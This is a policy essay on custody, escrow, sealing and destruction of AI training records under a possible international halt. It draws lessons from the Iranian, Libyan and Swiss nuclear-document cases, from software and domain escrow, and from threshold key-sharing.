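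Iran's hidden archive would have sped up a restart of its weapons program only if weapon design took longer than enrichment. A state can do both at once, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. If enrichment took 12 months and design took 18 months without the archive but 9 with it, the archive would cut the total from 18 months to 12. If enrichment took two years, the archive would save no time. The 2015 agreement concentrated on uranium and centrifuges, and while those limits held, the archive did less harm than its discovery suggested.

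But they did considerable political harm. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement eight days after Netanyahu's speech. He had opposed it for years and might well have left anyway, but the archive gave him evidence that Iran had entered the agreement dishonestly.

### How to ask for records

The 2015 agreement banned several activities useful for designing a bomb, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer, but it did not require Iran to list or surrender the results of earlier work. Under a separate plan, the IAEA asked Iran for written explanations and related documents on certain questions about the past, and Iran answered without revealing the archive. Iraq had a much broader duty to disclose and lied for four years. Requiring disclosure therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will produce the records, but it at least makes hiding an archive a breach.

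The Iranian case is a reason to demand every record, but the Iraqi case shows a danger in relying on that demand. A state that has destroyed its files can't hand them over, and inspectors may conclude that it is hiding them. AI laboratories could face the same suspicion, because their postmortems are patchy and they would often be missing records for innocent reasons.

An inventory made before the halt would reduce the problem. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory is hiding records, and they ask for a file that a cheating laboratory would fail to produce 60 per cent of the time. If honest laboratories also fail 30 per cent of the time because their files are poorly kept, a missing file raises the chance of cheating to 67 per cent. If inspectors instead ask only for files in an agreed inventory, so that honest laboratories fail 5 per cent of the time, a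 missing file raises the chance to 92 per cent. The inventory also protects honest laboratories from questions about files that never existed.

Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to submit its declaration. Iraq's false statements were deliberate, but even an honest AI laboratory could hardly list years of experiments that quickly, and its first declaration would contain mistakes. Ekéus advised Iraq to reveal everything at once, because each late disclosure did it more damage. Laboratories could follow that advice more easily if they had a fixed period to correct their declarations without penalty.

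Inspectors could also test a declaration against records they already had. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019) wanted the IAEA to require Iran to hand over the rest of the archive. Israel's copies would have been a poor check on what Iran handed over, because Iran knew which safes the Israeli agents had emptied and could have held back papers from the others. When an engineer copies a laboratory's files, the originals stay in place, so nothing is missing to show the laboratory which files were copied. If inspectors secretly had a random fifth of a laboratory's files and the laboratory left 20 files out of its declaration, the chance that inspectors had none of those 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. A laboratory that hid only one file would escape detection four times out of five, and a real informant's copies would not be random.

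## Libya and Switzerland: weapon designs surrendered, sealed and shredded

Libya and Switzerland both ended up with nuclear weapon designs from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan. Libya had bought its set, and it let the IAEA seal the designs and the United States remove them. Swiss police seized the other set from three engineers under criminal investigation, and the government shredded it along with most of the evidence in the case. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq and Iran, officials knew exactly where these papers were. They still had to decide who should hold them, and they could not tell how many other copies existed.

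### Libya hands over its designs

Khan's network supplied Libya with centrifuges for enriching uranium and, in late 2001 or early 2002, with documents on how to design and make a bomb. In October 2003 the authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts for Libya at the Italian port of Taranto. On 19 December, after long negotiations with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. It provided the design documents to the IAEA the same month, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The Acronym Institute reports that Britain and the United States already had copies by then.

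In January 2004 the IAEA's spokesman said the drawings were under the agency's seal and secure (CBS News, *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*). They were soon in Washington, where American experts were to open them in front of UN officials, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). The United States also promised the IAEA access to the papers for its investigation of the Khan network.

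As in South Africa, most IAEA staff could not lawfully look at weapon designs. Weapons experts from the United States, one of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, could judge the drawings without learning much from them. American officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had moved the papers under armed escort because even an incomplete design could help someone develop a weapon. They also thought that if Libya had tried to explode a device built from the design, it would probably have caused a serious accident.

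The documents were still outside Libya under IAEA seal in September 2008. By then the IAEA had examined them, interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network, and obtained information from Pakistan. It had worked out where most of the sensitive information probably came from and how it had travelled. If Libya had burned the papers in December 2003, the inspectors would have had much less evidence.

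The inspectors still had to find out whether Libya had given the design to anyone else. Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) described this open question as a major caveat to the IAEA's findings that August. The inspectors also visited military workshops and research institutes, including some in the missile programme, to find out whether Libya had worked on the design.

The IAEA used two grades of confidence when it assessed Libya's statements. It called a statement "consistent" with its findings if it had enough information to support the statement, and "not inconsistent" if it had too little to confirm the statement but nothing credible against it. It graded Libya's claim never to have worked on the weapon design "not inconsistent". Inspectors of an AI pause could use the same grades for a laboratory's claim to have handed over every copy, though I doubt that many such claims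 would earn "consistent".

Libya's first account of more than twenty years of secret nuclear work was four pages long. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) explains that missing supporting documents limited the agency's ability to confirm that Libya's declarations were complete. Libya later said that it had lost many administrative files during repeated reorganisations.

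In 2006 Libya showed the inspectors two boxes of microfiches with designs for four nuclear facilities, one of them a pilot plant for extracting plutonium. The numbers on the boxes were not consecutive, and the most sensitive parts of the designs were missing. Libya insisted it had received nothing more. The inspectors identified some of the engineering companies from the drawings and interviewed engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986 without knowing who the client was. An AI laboratory that numbered its archive consecutively before a halt would make missing files easier to notice, at least if it did so before it had a reason to hide any.

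### What inspectors learn from a seal

A typical IAEA seal joins the ends of a wire or optical fibre that runs through the lid or door of a container. Anyone who opens the container has to cut the loop or force the seal. The traditional metal seal is a two-part cap with unique marks on the inside. Technicians photograph the marks before use and check them against the photograph once an inspector returns the seal. An electronic seal sends light through the fibre and records the time of every interruption.

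A broken seal is evidence that something has disturbed the container, possibly by accident. Inspectors cannot tell from the seal who broke it or what happened inside, so they have to check the contents again. For uranium, that check is usually enough. The IAEA measured two small cylinders of uranium gas in Libya, found natural uranium in one and depleted uranium in the other, and could repeat the measurements if it suspected a switch. With a set of drawings, inspectors could count the pages, find them all present and still not know whether somebody had photographed them.

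Inspectors also learn more from an intact seal on uranium than from one on a document. If they measured the uranium before sealing it, they can assume that the same amount is still there, so none of it is in a secret plant. An intact seal on a document shows only that nobody has opened that copy since it was sealed. Libya could have sent a scan to another country in 2002, and the seal of 2004 would have looked the same.

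Inspectors discover a broken metal seal only when they next visit. If they come every 90 days, somebody who opens the container just after a visit has nearly three months before anyone notices. A state that steals uranium still needs time to turn it into a bomb, so a warning after three months might come early enough. But a laboratory could copy its training record in an afternoon, and inspectors could not then take the information back. An electronic seal that reported a break immediately would warn them sooner, but they would still arrive too late to stop the copying.

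The Libyan papers were in a form of joint custody, in which the United States held them and the IAEA controlled the seal. The IAEA needed American cooperation to reach the papers, and the Americans could not open them alone without leaving evidence. Similar rules applied to other Libyan material in the United States, where officials opened the seals with IAEA staff present.

The United States could still have cut the seal if it was willing to be caught. It had little reason to, because it already had a copy and far better designs of its own. A laboratory that kept its sealed training record on its own premises would be much more tempted to break the seal.

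### Switzerland shreds the Tinner files

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers suspected of making and exporting centrifuge parts for the Khan network. The fullest account of what happened to their papers is *Affaire Tinner* (2009), by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence and state-security work.

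Prosecutors searched the Tinners' home in November 2004 and asked IAEA experts to help assess the technical papers. In spring 2006 the experts found plans for nuclear weapons among them, about 200 pages or 30 to 40 computer files. In October 2006 officials realised that the family still had the originals of the data seized two years earlier. When the police went back for them, they seized so much material, including many duplicates, that nobody had finished sorting it a year later.

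On 2 November 2006 the American government offered to take the sensitive papers into safe custody and guarantee Swiss prosecutors access to them, much as it had done for the IAEA with Libya's papers. Christoph Blocher, the Swiss justice minister, didn't take up the offer, and his ministry never mentioned it in its proposals to the cabinet. The Swiss government later said a transfer had seemed inappropriate for reasons of sovereignty. A working group of officials preferred to give the papers to the IAEA, but the agency had already hinted that taking over weapon plans was outside its remit. Meanwhile the federal police guarded the files, and anyone who consulted them had to bring a second authorised person.

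On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of everything seized in the case. Its justice ministry argued that terrorists or a state seeking nuclear weapons might obtain the plans, that Switzerland was breaking the NPT merely by having them, and that the United States was pressing for action. President Pascal Couchepin gave the first two reasons publicly the following May, as Swissinfo reported.

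The ministry had other reasons for destroying the harmless papers. Sorting the papers would have taken several person-years and required more experts, who would then have seen the secrets. Even a careful search might have missed something.

The IAEA agreed to watch the destruction but asked the Swiss to do it in stages. Its experts had found new information about the network's business dealings in the files in December. They proposed destroying the weapon plans and enrichment papers first and keeping the rest, which might help identify unknown suppliers. In February 2008 they chose about 20 binders for further study, and American officials checked the selection. The Swiss destroyed everything else between 25 and 27 February and the binders on 6 June.

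The ministry had warned the cabinet that destroying the documents would almost empty the case file and force the charges to be dropped. Andreas Müller, the magistrate who opened the next stage of the investigation in March 2008, told reporters he had not been warned of the destruction, according to Inside Story. He could read the 20 binders but was allowed to take only handwritten notes, and he gave up in April. When he asked the federal police to help him recover copies of the lost papers, the head of the federal police office refused, reasoning that an order to destroy documents must also forbid anyone to get them back, even though these included bank statements and shipping papers.

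The prosecution continued in a reduced form. In 2012 a federal court convicted all three Tinners under a shortened procedure, on terms they had agreed with prosecutors, and none of them went back to prison. Nobody knows what a full trial with the original evidence would have established about the network or its customers.

The Délégation found the destruction disproportionate. In its view, the NPT barred Switzerland from acquiring weapon plans in order to build a bomb, but allowed it to keep them for a limited time as evidence, and did not restrict technical knowledge of enrichment. The government could have tightened security instead, and the police could have finished the sorting in time if the cabinet had ordered it at the end of 2006.

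The committee also suspected that American pressure had worried the government more than the risk of proliferation had. The Tinners had worked for American intelligence, and the United States had asked the Swiss to keep this secret. *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, in Arms Control Today, quotes a diplomat who thought that a country able to protect its numbered bank accounts could guard a few CDs, and who suspected that the real purpose of the destruction was to hide the collaboration. The evidence for that is circumstantial. An AI laboratory facing a lawsuit or an accident inquiry could also have its own reasons to welcome an order to erase its logs.

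### The copies that survived

Others also had copies of many of the files. In June 2003, before the Swiss investigation began, six American agents searched the Tinners' home and copied all the electronic data, according to a letter Blocher wrote to other ministers. In 2006, the Swiss government gave the IAEA copies of the papers the agency wanted. The Délégation concluded that the cabinet must have known that copies of many of the documents existed both in Switzerland and abroad.

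Khan had the weapon plans digitised, so no one could establish how many copies existed. In October 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said that plans for centrifuges and nuclear weapons could fit on a single CD-ROM. Two years later the IAEA reported that members of the network had access to substantial information on making a weapon. Much of what the network supplied was in electronic form and easy to pass on.

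Then another set of the shredded files turned up in Switzerland. Officials had collected the originals in three guarded rooms, and foreign experts had inspected them before the destruction, but they had all missed this set. In June 2009 the cabinet ordered that the sensitive part, about 100 of the file's more than 1,000 pages, be destroyed quickly, according to *Planned shredding of nuclear papers "illegal"* (2009). The parliamentary committee objected again. Committee member Hansruedi Stadler said that no international obligation required the destruction, and the committee said the IAEA accepted that Switzerland could store the file safely.

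The safety a government gains by destroying its copy of a file depends on how many other copies exist. In an invented example, six parties hold the same file, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4 per cent a year. If one party destroys its copy, the chance falls only to 9.6 per cent. Destroying the only copy would eliminate the risk. Real holders are not equally careful, and a copy on a smuggler's laptop is much more dangerous than one in a police vault. Switzerland probably destroyed one of the better-protected copies.

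### What an AI agreement could borrow

| | Libya | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The United States held the papers under IAEA seal | Swiss police held them until their destruction |
| Witnesses | IAEA staff, at the sealing and the opening | IAEA experts, at the destruction |
| Evidence lost | None through the sealing, though many of Libya's own files were already missing | Nearly all the papers seized in the criminal case |
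| Copies left | At least with Britain and the United States | With the United States and the IAEA, plus a further Swiss set |

Neither government could solve the completeness problem, but Libya's approach did less damage. Libya's papers stayed available to investigators, and a later government could still have decided to destroy them. Switzerland lost both advantages by shredding its papers and gained little extra protection.

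Libya's choice of custodian would be hard to repeat with AI, however. The United States had nothing to gain from a flawed bomb design, but it would gain a good deal from a leading Chinese laboratory's training record, as China would from an American one. The NPT also gives a special status to the five states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, while no treaty gives any government a similar status for AI. A small laboratory might safely deposit its record with the government of a leading AI power, but the leading laboratories would need a custodian that couldn't use the record, or several custodians that could open it only together.

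The American offer to Switzerland guaranteed courts access to the papers while someone else guarded them, and an AI agreement should copy that provision. The agreement should also let courts have copies of documents that pose no danger. After the first round of shredding in Bern, the IAEA's interests alone determined which papers the magistrate could still read, and those papers mostly concerned a different suspect.

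If an agreement requires destruction, doing it in stages would be worth the extra work. Laboratories could destroy the most dangerous training code and configurations first, and keep incident reports, contracts and computing logs until inspectors and courts had finished with them. They would have to start sorting well before the deadline. The Swiss police estimated that sorting one family's papers would take several person-years. A frontier laboratory has far more files, although software could do much of the sorting.

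The Swiss government also thought that keeping the plans at all broke the law. An agreement that banned possession of training records should specify which courts, inspectors and custodians may still hold them and for how long. Otherwise an official who finds a runbook among seized papers may decide that shredding it is safest.

Blocher's ministry tried to keep the Tinner affair secret by writing as little as possible. The Délégation could find no trace of several proposals the working group had made to Blocher, and concluded that officials had destroyed them as soon as they had served their purpose. The later team that organised the shredding kept fairly complete notes, so the dates and the number of binders are known. The parties to a halt should keep notes at least as complete on any training records they destroy, including who asked for the destruction and what alternatives they turned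 down.

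## Escrow with several keys: from software deposits to an international archive

An agreement could keep the United States and China from reading each other's training records by requiring that each record be encrypted and its key divided among several parties, so that no custodian could read the files alone. Most parts of this scheme already exist. Software developers deposit source code with commercial agents, companies that run internet domains deposit their data daily, and officers from outside organisations help guard the key that secures the internet's address system.

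### Source code in escrow

A business that licenses specialised software usually receives a program that it can run but not easily change, while the developer keeps the source code. If the developer goes bankrupt, nobody may be able to repair the program. Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits the code and each new version with an independent agent, who releases the code to the customer after an event named in the contract, such as bankruptcy. Escode's *The case for technology escrow* describes a publishing business that relied on such a release after its software developer ran out of money and closed. The business wanted to maintain the program and keep selling it.

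Escrow agents also sell tests of deposits, because a customer might otherwise learn only after a bankruptcy that the deposit is useless. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* and Escode's *Escrow verification services* together describe roughly five levels of testing.

| Test | What the agent does | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | Records each file's name, size, type and hash | The files may be the wrong ones |
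| Deposit analysis | Reads the documentation and code, and looks for missing components | The code may not compile |
| Build | Recreates the developer's environment and compiles the code | The result may differ from the program in use |
| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the one in use | The program may not run properly elsewhere |
| Full usability | Tests whether the rebuilt program works | Later versions may be missing |

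According to Escode's *Enterprise escrow best practices report*, more than 76 per cent of the deposits sent to the escrow agent Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete, and the developer had to supply more before they could be compiled. The figure is undated and comes from a company that sells the tests. It also covers only deposits that someone chose to have analysed, so the rate for all deposits could be higher or lower.

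Developers often seem to leave things out of escrow deposits even when they have no obvious reason to cheat. Codekeeper's *What is software verification* lists common faults, including missing components, build scripts that call the developer's internal servers, and documentation that assumes knowledge the deposit doesn't include. An AI laboratory's training code would probably have all of these faults, since its engineers wrote it for their own machines and colleagues. Inspectors should therefore expect even an honest laboratory's first deposit to be poor, and give the laboratory time to fix it.

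### The daily deposits of internet registries

A registry keeps the master list of names under an internet ending such as .com. If it fails, websites and email addresses under that ending could stop working. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, therefore requires registries to deposit their data with an escrow agent. *Registry Data Escrow Specification* (Lozano, 2020) aims to let a different registry rebuild the service without the first one's help. It recommends checking that the contents are "meaningful" and forbids depositing passwords and other login credentials. The same ban would suit training code, which may contain credentials for a laboratory's live systems.

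ICANN (2026), in its agreement with Verisign for the .web domain, requires a full deposit every Sunday and at least the latest changes on the other six days. With each deposit, Verisign must state that it has inspected the data and found it complete and accurate. The escrow agent then has 24 hours to check the deposit and report to ICANN. Either ICANN or Verisign can appoint an outside auditor to examine the agent's work.

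Verisign encrypts the deposits with the escrow agent's public key, so the agent can read them. ICANN's *Data escrow report* (2007) describes a practice in which the agent decrypted each deposit to check where it came from, then destroyed the decrypted copy. This depends on trusting one company, which may be reasonable for lists of domain names but would be much less reasonable for frontier training code.

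ICANN can obtain all the deposits within 24 hours if the contract ends, the registry goes bankrupt or a court orders their release. It can also obtain them if a Sunday deposit is missing or faulty and the registry does not correct it within seven days of ICANN's notice. The same deadline applies after five missing or faulty Monday-to-Saturday deposits within 30 days.

These rules favour release when something goes wrong, because delay would harm the public. An AI halt would need the opposite default. Automatic triggers would be risky because a laboratory might stage its own release event. Domain Incite, a trade publication, reports that in 2017 Atgron, the company behind .wed, apparently switched off its public directory of domain owners on purpose, to bring in an emergency operator and keep its customers' names working. ICANN (2017) appointed one on 8 December, but the dispute over Atgron's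 contract lasted until October 2020. Acting before the dispute ended did little harm when only 39 domain names were at stake. A laboratory that used the same tactic would recover its runbooks years before anyone ruled on whether it should have them.

### The officers who guard the root key

The internet's address system turns names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts with one key for the top of the system, the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how an affiliate of ICANN must protect this key.

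Seven officers hold credentials for the devices that contain the key, and any three of them can activate a device. Another secret, which protects the backups, is split into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. The officers and the people who hold the shares come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. They can't use the key by themselves, because the devices stay inside the operator's secure facilities.

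According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the officers usually meet four times a year. LACNIC's *DNS root key signing* lists four officers who took part in April 2025, one more than the minimum. Every officer's smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. The protection therefore comes from locked boxes, tamper-evident bags and the need for several people in the room.

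The operator also plans for lost key shares, and could create a new root key if every copy disappeared. A lost training record would be harder to replace, so an AI archive would need more protection against lost keys than the root zone has.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's experts on this subject, had to annul its 2025 election because of a lost key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that decrypting the result took key material from all three trustees, and one had lost his. Requiring all three stopped two trustees from colluding to read the votes, but it also let one honest mistake make the result unreadable. The association will now require only two of the three keys, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

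### Committing to a record without showing it

Before a halt, laboratories could deposit fingerprints of their files, called hashes. In practice nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The laboratory also can't swap in another file afterwards, because finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible if the hash function is sound.

The laboratory should add a secret random number to each file before hashing it. Without one, a rival could work out an unpublished configuration by hashing likely versions until one matched. This might take only a few thousand attempts if the configuration differs from a public one only in its learning rate. Inspectors can also supply a random number for the laboratory to include, which proves that it computed the hash after receiving that number.

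Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, extend this idea to long declarations that a state reveals piece by piece. They use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a record has four files with hashes h₁ to h₄. The laboratory hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

a = H(h₁, h₂)  b = H(h₃, h₄)  r = H(a, b)

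The laboratory publishes only r, the root. To prove that file 4 was in the record, it shows inspectors the file and its random numbers, along with h₃ and a. The inspectors recompute h₄, b and r, and learn nothing about the contents of the other files. Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so a laboratory with a million files would need to supply only 20 hashes.

The choice of hash function matters more in an arms-control agreement than in business. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. EscrowTech's file listings use SHA-1 and the older MD5, which are adequate for detecting accidental damage but not for preventing cheating. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a function it trusts and combining the two, so that the commitment holds if either is secure.

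### Splitting a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of dividing a secret among several shareholders. In the simplest version, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each shareholder receives one other point on the line. Any two shareholders can find the line, and so the secret, but one point is not enough to determine it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime.

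In a small example with three shareholders, the prime is 11, the secret is 7 and the slope, which has to be random, is 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, which gives these shares:

f(1) = 10  f(2) = 13 ≡ 2  f(3) = 16 ≡ 5 (mod 11)

Any two of them are enough to recover the secret.

| Shares combined | Slope (mod 11) | Secret (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 ≡ 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
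| f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 2 × 3 = −4 ≡ 7 |
| f(1) = 10 and f(3) = 5 | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 ≡ 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 10 can find a slope that fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, and has no reason to prefer any of them. A real scheme uses a prime so large that guessing the secret is hopeless. To require three shareholders to open the archive, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that has one more random coefficient.

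A shareholder could sabotage the opening by handing in a false share. If the second shareholder gave 3 instead of 2, the first two shares would produce a slope of 4 and a secret of 6. The parties would have the wrong key and might not know whom to blame. They can prevent this by publishing a hash of each share when they create it and checking each submitted share against its hash at the opening.

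### Depositing a training record

The laboratory would first declare its files and the systems that store them. It would then build a Merkle tree from the files and give inspectors the root before anyone moved the files, so that inspectors could detect later changes. It could add empty entries to the tree to hide how many files it has.

Next it would encrypt the record. The parties could have a tamper-resistant device generate the key, as the root-zone operator does with the secret for its backups. If the laboratory generated the key, it could keep a copy and open the record without the shares. Each laboratory's record should have a separate key, so that opening one would not expose the others.

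The device would then decrypt the record inside a secure facility, where an independent team would test it by trying to rebuild a small permitted training run. Escode's *Independent build verification* describes a commercial equivalent, in which a consultant rebuilds the software in a new environment and documents every fix. For training code, the team could repeat one of the laboratory's old small runs and compare its loss curve with the one in the experiment log.

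Under the MIRI draft, a run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. By the draft's figures, that is nearly 3,000 hours on one H100 chip, or about a week on 16. But a run on 16 chips would not test the code that coordinates thousands of them, which is among the most valuable parts of the record. Inspectors could allow a run on 10,000 chips in a monitored data centre for about 15 minutes. This would stay within the limit and might be long enough to check that the code starts, trains and saves a checkpoint. It would not show whether the record could help engineers fix the failures that occur in a run lasting several months.

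After the test, the device would split the key, give the shares to their holders and erase its own copy. The laboratory would also have to erase its originals, or the escrow would only have created an extra copy. Proving erasure is a separate problem. The laboratory also uses some of the code every day to run existing models, so it would need to keep that part or receive a version without the training functions.

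Several states would hold copies of the encrypted archive to protect it from fire, war and careless custodians. Extra copies add little risk as long as the key stays secure. The key shares should be kept elsewhere, preferably in states that hold no copy.

Auditors could regularly hash the encrypted copies and compare them without opening the archive. They could also adopt IANA's rule that every holder of a recovery share must prove once a year that they still have it. Suppose that opening the archive takes any three of five shares and that each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing theirs in a given year. If nobody checks for 20 years, the chance that at least three are lost, so that too few remain to open the archive, is about 21 per cent. If the parties check every year and replace any missing shares at once, the chance over the same period is less than 0.2 per cent.

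Archived files also become harder to run as chips and supporting software change. ICANN's escrow agents avoid much of this problem because they receive new deposits daily and keep each one for only a year. A record that is never updated would need occasional tests to check that it can still be rebuilt, and each test would require assembling the key and exposing the files. The parties could reduce this exposure by keeping a small, less sensitive part of the code under its own key and testing that part most often.

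### Who should be able to open it

A release rule has to prevent an early opening without making a lawful one impossible. If a rule requires k shares out of n, k dishonest holders can open the archive early, while n − k + 1 holders can block a lawful opening by refusing or by losing their shares. The table compares rules for an agreement led by the United States and China, and the last row adds three neutral states.

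| Release rule | Holders needed for an early release | Refusals that cause deadlock | Lost keys that lock the archive for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either great power alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both great powers together | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Any three of the five states | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first rule would be almost useless against open breakout, because a state leaving the agreement could take its laboratories' records with it. It could also take its rival's records, unless each state held the key only to its own records.

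Requiring both powers to consent is closest to the MIRI draft, whose Executive Council decides by consensus. It prevents either power from opening the archive alone but gives a violator a veto. Suppose China secretly kept its own record and began to train, and the United States then asked for its own laboratories' files. China could refuse, and the American laboratories would be no better off than if they had destroyed their records. Losing either side's key would have the same effect, as the IACR found.

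The majority rule does better on all three risks if the holders act independently. Suppose each state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to an early release, and a separate 10 per cent chance of losing or withholding its share when a release is lawful. If either of two states can release the records alone, the chance of an early release is 19 per cent and the chance of a blocked one is 1 per cent. If both must agree, the chances are 1 per cent and 19 per cent respectively. If any three of five states can release the records, both risks fall to about 0.9 per cent.

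In practice the holders would not be independent. A great power could pressure neutral states that depend on its trade or protection. If it won over two of the three, it could open the archive against the other power's wishes. The three neutral states could also open it without either power's support, which both powers would probably find unacceptable.

A two-part rule would prevent some of this. The device could create two keys that work only together, give each great power a copy of the first, and split the second among five neutral states so that any three could restore it. Opening the archive would then take at least one great power and three neutral states, so neither power could veto a release by itself. Under the same 10 per cent assumptions, the chance of an early release would be about 0.2 per cent and the chance of a blocked release about 1.9 per cent. Drafters who feared theft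 more than delay might accept that trade-off.

The agreement would have to set a timetable and give the key holders conditions for deciding whether the halt should end, because cryptography can only establish whether enough shares have been supplied. IANA's policy requires the root-zone operator to be able to hold a key ceremony at 30 days' notice. A similar rule for an AI archive would fit within the four months that Finke allows for withdrawal, although engineers would need the remaining time to get the code working.

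Inspectors checking whether a technique predates the halt might need to see only one file and its proof, not the whole archive. If the parties encrypted different parts of the archive under different keys, the agreement could set a lower threshold for supervised searches than for returning a complete record.

### Theft, seizure and trade secrets

An international archive would be an obvious target for spies. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites RAND Corporation research finding that even heavy spending on security may not stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, and training records would presumably be no safer. But the files are already on laboratory servers, where employees need to read them every day. A thief who broke into the archive would get only encrypted files and would need enough key shares from other places to read them. The files would be most vulnerable during the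 tests and the final release, when readable copies exist in one room.

During a long halt, a thief could also keep a copy of the encrypted files until somebody breaks the cipher. Philippe and colleagues point out that the parties can replace their hash commitments if the hash function becomes doubtful. But the parties could not re-encrypt a stolen copy. Encrypting the archive twice with unrelated ciphers would help, since the thief would have to break both.

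The host state might seize the archive, or one of its courts might demand it. ICANN's agreement has a useful clause on court orders, which requires the escrow agent to notify ICANN and the registry of any order, unless the law forbids it, and to allow them time to challenge it. No clause would stop a government from taking the archive by force, but it would get only an encrypted copy, and other states would still have theirs. The host could do more harm by threatening holders of key shares who lived on its territory, which is a reason to choose people who live elsewhere.

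Rivals might learn something during the rebuild test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model with biology questions. The non-profit OpenMined put the model and the questions into a secure enclave, hardware that protects data even while a computer is processing it. This kept the questions hidden from Anthropic and the weights hidden from the institute. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

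Secrets are harder to protect during a rebuild, because someone has to read the error messages and repair the code. Vetted engineers from neutral states could do this without carrying devices in or out, though they would remember some of what they saw. Having the laboratory's own staff make the repairs would protect its secrets better, but the test would no longer show that anyone else could use the deposit.

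Companies would also worry about losing their property. Commercial escrow offers some reassurance, since developers regularly deposit valuable code, and under the .web agreement the registry still owns its deposits while the contract lasts. But an AI laboratory, unlike a software developer, would not keep a working copy, so it would lose access to methods that were expensive to develop. The agreement could at least guarantee that custodians would return a record only to the laboratory that made it, and could fund custody so that no record was lost over an unpaid bill.

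The escrow arrangement would also have to provide for a laboratory that went out of business during the halt. VITA's *Source code escrow*, guidance from the US state of Virginia, explains that American bankruptcy law lets a customer enforce an escrow agreement that accompanies a software licence. A halt agreement would have no such customer. If the laboratory's creditors acquired its right to the record, they might sell that right to the highest bidder, so states should settle in advance whether a buyer could claim the record.

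### What a hash cannot prove

The hash lets inspectors confirm that the files taken out of the archive are the same ones the laboratory deposited. Inspectors also need to know that the laboratory deposited its entire training record and that no copies of the deposited files remain elsewhere. The hash gives no evidence on either point, because the laboratory computes it only from the files it chooses to submit.

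Other checks can reveal some omissions. A rebuild test fails if an essential file is missing, and an experiment log may list a configuration that nobody deposited. Neither check can detect a duplicate that a laboratory has kept for a covert breakout.

Philippe and colleagues' plan for North Korea addresses a similar problem by covering the country with a grid of 151,200 points. Every point has an entry in the tree, though only 100 to 200 are likely to contain a relevant site. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the point, and North Korea has to reveal whether it declared anything there. If it declared nothing, inspectors visit. This works because the country has a limited area and a missile site is hard to move unseen. No such map exists of the places where a laboratory could hide a file, and the laboratory could move the file before inspectors arrived.

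Inspectors would have a better chance if an informant brought them a file, because they could ask the laboratory to prove that the file was in its tree. If the laboratory could not, and the file was clearly its own work from before the halt, they would have caught an omission. If the laboratory could, they would know that a copy existed outside escrow, but not whether the laboratory had kept it on purpose or the informant had taken it home before the deposit.

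## Laws and orders that require AI records to be deleted or kept

Escrow and destruction would both require a laboratory to erase the training record from its own machines. American regulators and courts already order companies and individuals to erase AI models, data and code, and often rely on a sworn promise of compliance. Other laws require AI companies to keep some of the documents that a pause agreement might want destroyed.

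### Deletion orders from the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Three later orders applied the same reasoning to AI models.

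| Company and year | What it had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models and algorithms built with app users' biometric information, and face data from users who hadn't consented | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models and algorithms built with children's personal information | 90 days |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Photos and videos from its facial-recognition system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | 45 days |

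Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete, within 30 days, the photos of people who had asked to close their accounts. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss service that had collected data from children as young as eight. WW's settlement was the first in a children's privacy case to require deleting algorithms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in its shops.

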